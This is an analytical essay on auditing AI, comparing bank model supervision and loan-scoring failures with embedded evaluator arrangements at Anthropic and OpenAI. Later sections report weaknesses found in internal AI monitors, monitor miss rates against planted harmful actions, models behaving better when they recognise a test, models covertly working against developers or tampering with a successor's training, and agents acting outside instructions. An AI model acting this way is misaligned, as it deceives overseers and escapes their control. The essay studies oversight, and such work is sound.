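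Six cases are too few to estimate how often examiners succeed, and they are a biased sample. Public cases undercount what supervision catches, by an unknown amount, because bank examination findings are mostly confidential by law. If an examiner finds a bad model and the bank fixes it, the public normally hears nothing, whereas a failure that costs $6 billion leads to Senate hearings. For example, the New York State Department of Financial Services mentioned in its Apple Card report that in the previous year its examiners had found and corrected problems at other, unnamed lenders, including weak safeguards for outside suppliers and too much staff discretion over loan applications.

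Employees were better placed than anyone else to find errors because they could compare versions and read the code. But people at both investment firms knew of a problem for months or years before clients did. AXA Rosenberg's clients made accurate complaints, yet the firm took over nine months after discovering the error to tell them. A buyer can rely less on a supplier's candour if the contract requires prompt notice of known errors and the supplier's staff can report errors directly to the buyer.

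The combining rule was clearly at fault only in AXA Rosenberg's case, where the intended rule was reasonable but the code didn't carry it out. At Two Sigma, the unauthorised changes affected how the models complemented each other, which is close to a fault in the combination. JPMorgan's mistake was in a formula inside one model. The allegations against Earnest and SafeRent concerned what their scores included or left out, and those against Meta concerned how its software used people's characteristics. These cases support spending part of an audit on the code that connects the judges, and a larger part on the judges' inputs and the results. But outsiders rarely see combining rules, so faults in them may be less likely to become public.

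The payments probably differ more than the harm does. AXA Rosenberg's clients got back $217 million because the firm could calculate what each portfolio had lost. It is harder to calculate what a tenant lost by not getting an apartment. Earnest's $2.5 million went to the state, which may choose to pass some of it on to consumers. If fines are the main incentive to check a signal, suppliers have much more reason to look for errors that cost investors money than for errors that hurt applicants.

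### Less federal enforcement and more state action

Federal agencies used to be more involved in lending and housing cases. The Justice Department and the housing department filed a statement of interest in the SafeRent lawsuit in January 2023. Between October 2021 and October 2024, the Justice Department reached more than a dozen settlements, worth over $130 million, with lenders accused of avoiding Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. In 2025 it asked courts to end several of these settlements early.

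The CFPB announced in April 2025 that it would cut its examinations by half. It also stopped bringing discrimination cases based on statistics alone, and tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, which led to a long court fight. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, and in 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

The executive order of April 2025 rests partly on the concern that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to take race into account, a concern the CFPB later repeated. The CFPB also said it wanted to concentrate on intentional discrimination with identifiable victims and on measurable losses, and to leave to the states what they can do themselves. These aims have some merit for an agency with limited staff, and a statistical gap alone doesn't prove discrimination, as the Apple Card inquiry found. But victims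 of hidden scores are seldom identifiable, because a refused applicant can't see how the software scored anyone else. A pattern across thousands of decisions is often the only available sign of a problem. The couples who complained about the Apple Card were unusual because they could compare their results.

States have taken over some of this work. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* places the Earnest settlement among state actions that followed the federal retreat. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules for lending, housing and employment, including decisions that use automated tools. New York amended its consumer protection law the same month to let its attorney general pursue unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones. The New York City Comptroller has proposed state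 and city measures to fill gaps left by cuts at the CFPB.

The Earnest settlement also shows how much a state's case can depend on federal law. Massachusetts alleged that using the college default rate violated ECOA and therefore the state's consumer protection law. The change to Regulation B gives lenders a stronger answer to that argument. But Massachusetts also alleged that the practice was by itself unfair under state law, and its complaint about inaccurate refusal notices relied on federal duties that still exist. Other states can make both claims if their laws are as broad. Where state law is narrower, an applicant may have to sue privately, and must first discover that a score existed.

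## Who audits, and whether bank-style supervision suits AI developers

Insiders, journalists and plaintiffs exposed most of the faults in those cases, sometimes after years. An audit could find such faults sooner, but how much it finds depends on who conducts it. Four kinds of auditor could examine the loan signal.

| Question | The lender's own validators | A firm the supplier pays | An independent body with negotiated access | A public supervisor |
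|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The lender | The supplier | Usually donors | Taxpayers, or fees from the firms it supervises |
| Who sets the scope? | The lender, within its contract | The supplier | Both sides, by negotiation | The supervisor, within the law |
| What can the auditor see? | The lender's results and whatever the contract allows | As much as the supplier chooses to show | Whatever the agreement lists | Whatever the law lets it demand |
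| Who may publish? | The lender, unless the contract forbids it | Usually the supplier | The body, after any redactions | The supervisor, though it keeps most routine findings confidential |
| What follows a bad finding? | The lender can limit or stop its use of the signal | The supplier decides whether to fix the fault | The body can criticise the supplier in public | Orders, fines or limits on the business |

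The lender's validators have more reason to look for bad loans than for wrongful refusals, because the lender notices only the losses from bad loans. The lender would probably recover little of those losses from the supplier because, according to American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. A lender that pays $300,000 a year and loses $2 million through a faulty signal would still be $1.7 million worse off.

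An audit firm paid by the supplier may get the most access, since it can sign a confidentiality agreement and has no use for the supplier's rule. But the supplier chooses the firm and can withhold a bad report. If a signal has a serious fault and each of three firms has an independent 30% chance of missing it, a supplier that hires all three has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report. A lender should therefore ask for every audit the supplier has commissioned, including any it stopped early. The lender could also choose the firm and have the supplier pay a fixed fee.

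An independent body needs a supplier's permission to audit it, even though it doesn't need the supplier's money. If it criticises one supplier harshly, others may refuse it access. A public supervisor needs no permission and can compare firms. It might notice that ten lenders' signals all rely on the same language model, which no single lender could see. However, its priorities can change with the government, as the CFPB's did.

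### A method for outside reviewers

Outside reviewers of AI systems have no equivalent of accounting standards. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) proposed a common method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" for a check of a system's results after launch, and "assurance" for a review that also examines how an organisation produced those results and can begin during development. They argue that audits rarely hold anyone accountable, partly because auditors focus on a model's outputs and neglect the organisation around it. By their definitions, comparing the loan supplier's signals with defaults is an audit, and reviewing why the supplier chose its ten judges is assurance.

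Their method has four tools:

- A responsibility matrix sets out who should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether a system is worth building to monitoring it.
- An interview guide has separate questions for leaders, designers, developers, the staff who introduce the system, the people who use it and the people it affects.
- A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage and lets the reviewer rate both the process and its results.
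- A report template includes recommendations for improving the system.

The interviews could reveal things about the loan signal that tests of the signal alone would not, for example, that the supplier chose its six models on price, or that the lender's loan officers had noticed odd refusals and had nobody to tell.

The researchers applied the method to two working systems, one that a large private company used to tag business documents and one that a government agency used to allocate housing assistance. They then interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method is comprehensive, usable in different organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that reviewers need some flexibility and that the timing of a review matters.

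This evidence is encouraging but limited. The people who designed the method also carried out both trials, and the six experts only gave their opinion of it. Kim and colleagues didn't try to show that a better process causes better results, and they call for larger and longer studies. A useful next test would be whether two separate teams reviewing the same system give it the same ratings.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

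In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company should let outside evaluators work among its staff. He cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It thinks evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company.

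The terms resemble a resident examiner's in several ways. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the bonnet with employee-level access"). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

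METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, followed on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

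Readers can't check how METR reached that estimate. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, so METR's later reports will be a better test of them.

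Even so, the access revealed a less certain estimate than the one Anthropic had made public. Anthropic's published August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The published figure was as unhelpful as a supplier telling a lender that a signal was "below 0.18" when it was 0.179.

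In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A bank examiner does similar work when a bank reports a risk as just within its limit.

### OpenAI's terms for its four evaluators

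OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. The terms support his criticism, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

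| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, saved versions from training, data and records | A handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company may redact | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
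| Other limits on publishing | METR can't reveal redacted information when discussing it | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to use what staff tell it | Transluce can't publish results for models that only OpenAI uses |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether a redaction was justified | How the limits affect its conclusions | What access it requested and what OpenAI declined |

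Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. It takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace, approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

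The ban on publishing results for internal models is a serious limit. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before releasing it. For example, a model might try to tamper with its successor's training. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, so the committee could learn of such a problem, but the public would have to rely on the committee to act.

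METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings but report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

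Apollo's pilot examines whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the work. As a result, Apollo may be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described the right to explain such limits publicly as essential. Without that right, readers could wrongly conclude from a lack of findings that there was nothing to find.

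Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord, which he finds plausible. Transluce's six-week pilot and METR's much broader access at Anthropic would both count as such partnerships, so the public can learn little from the pledge alone about how thorough an audit will be.

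### What carries over from banking

Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, argued that examiners already have the tools to oversee banks' own use of AI. Extending the idea to AI developers takes a further argument. Banks and AI developers both depend on complex models that outsiders can't inspect, and both have commercial reasons to overlook faults in them. If those are the reasons banks need inventories, change records and effective challenge, then AI developers need them too.

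The model inventory used in bank-style supervision transfers easily to AI developers. A developer would list every model it runs, including internal ones, with the tasks each model performs and the monitoring system that covers it. An evaluator could then look for models running without a monitor.

Change records may be even more useful to an AI developer than to a bank. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind a 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who has saved versions from training can find out when a behaviour first appeared and what the developer had just changed. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error also did so by comparing two versions of a model.

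Effective challenge is harder to carry over from banks to AI developers. METR has the required expertise. METR says one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new ones.

METR's independence is less clear. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR is in a better position financially, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

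Rules on conflicts of interest would help, but excluding everyone with ties to the audited company could leave few people who understand the systems. Repeatable tests partly address this, because a second evaluator with no ties to the company can rerun them. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed repeatable tests and expertise alongside access in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

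### Contracts in place of legal powers

An evaluator has much less authority than a bank examiner. US law lets an examiner question a national bank's officers under oath, and lets the OCC fine the bank or order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR has only the rights that Anthropic granted it. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke all of them, and that METR has too few staff for the job. Revocability matters most when an evaluator finds something serious just before a profitable release, because the developer then has the strongest reason to end the arrangement.

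One reply is that public criticism also puts pressure on developers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise it. This suggests that a developer will correct a document under criticism, but it doesn't show whether one would delay a product, which would cost far more.

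Legal powers achieve little if supervisors don't use them. The OCC received reports that JPMorgan had broken a risk limit and didn't follow them up. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes its own. A good contract can therefore make more findings public than bank supervision does.

A developer could also make its contract harder to escape by committing to a fixed two-year term, promising to explain publicly any decision to end it early, and sending every unredacted report to its board. But it could still decline to renew, and only a law can require a reluctant company to admit an evaluator. The EU's AI Act comes closer to this by letting the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to resident examiners is accurate about where they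 sit and what they can see, but overstates their power to act on problems.

### Too few outcomes to check

A lender with 400 loans near a signal of 0.10 expects about 40 defaults within a year, which is enough to test the signal. No one can test an AI system for catastrophic failures this way, because that would require letting many of them happen first.

A system that passes every test may still fail severely in use. If the true rate of severe failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result. After 10,000 clean tasks, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 severe failures a day for a system that performs a million tasks daily. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about 3 million clean tasks that resemble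 real use.

An evaluator can learn more by testing the safeguards directly, as METR did. Suppose it plants 300 harmful actions among an AI agent's ordinary work and the monitor misses 15, or 5%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. If agents attempt something this harmful once in 100,000 tasks, about one harmful attempt per 2 million tasks would get past the monitor. But real attempts may be harder to detect than planted ones, and the one-in-100,000 rate is a guess. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which is one reason Apollo Research wants deeper access.

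Minor failures provide some further evidence because they are much more common than severe ones. According to Сизов, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026. Evaluators can count these cases and look for causes that could also produce a severe failure.

Banks also face rare disasters, and before the 2008 crisis they relied on models that underestimated how far losses would coincide under extreme stress, according to American Banker. Supervisors now make large banks run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a specified disaster. For severe AI harms, stress tests are a better example to follow than the outcomes analysis that suits a credit score.

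### Models with many purposes

SR 26-2 assumes that a model has a stated purpose, which a validator can use to decide what to test. Customers may use the same general-purpose language model to read loan files and to write software, and its developer can't validate it for every task they might give it.

A developer can make specific claims that should hold for any task and let an evaluator test them. Apollo's pilot will assess four such claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. They include that training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight, and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. A developer's internal uses are narrower than its customers', so METR could ask a single question about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

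Each customer then has to validate its own use of the model. Only the lender and its supplier can find out whether a model overestimates the risk of self-employed applicants, because the developer has no loan files or defaults to check. But only the developer can trace the error to its training data, so the supplier needs a way to report it. This division of work fails when the customer validates nothing, for example when a landlord with six flats asks a chatbot to rank applicants. The developer's terms might forbid this, but the developer would struggle to notice, and no bank-style examiner would visit the landlord. Rejected applicants would have to rely on housing law, and would first have to learn that the landlord had used a chatbot.
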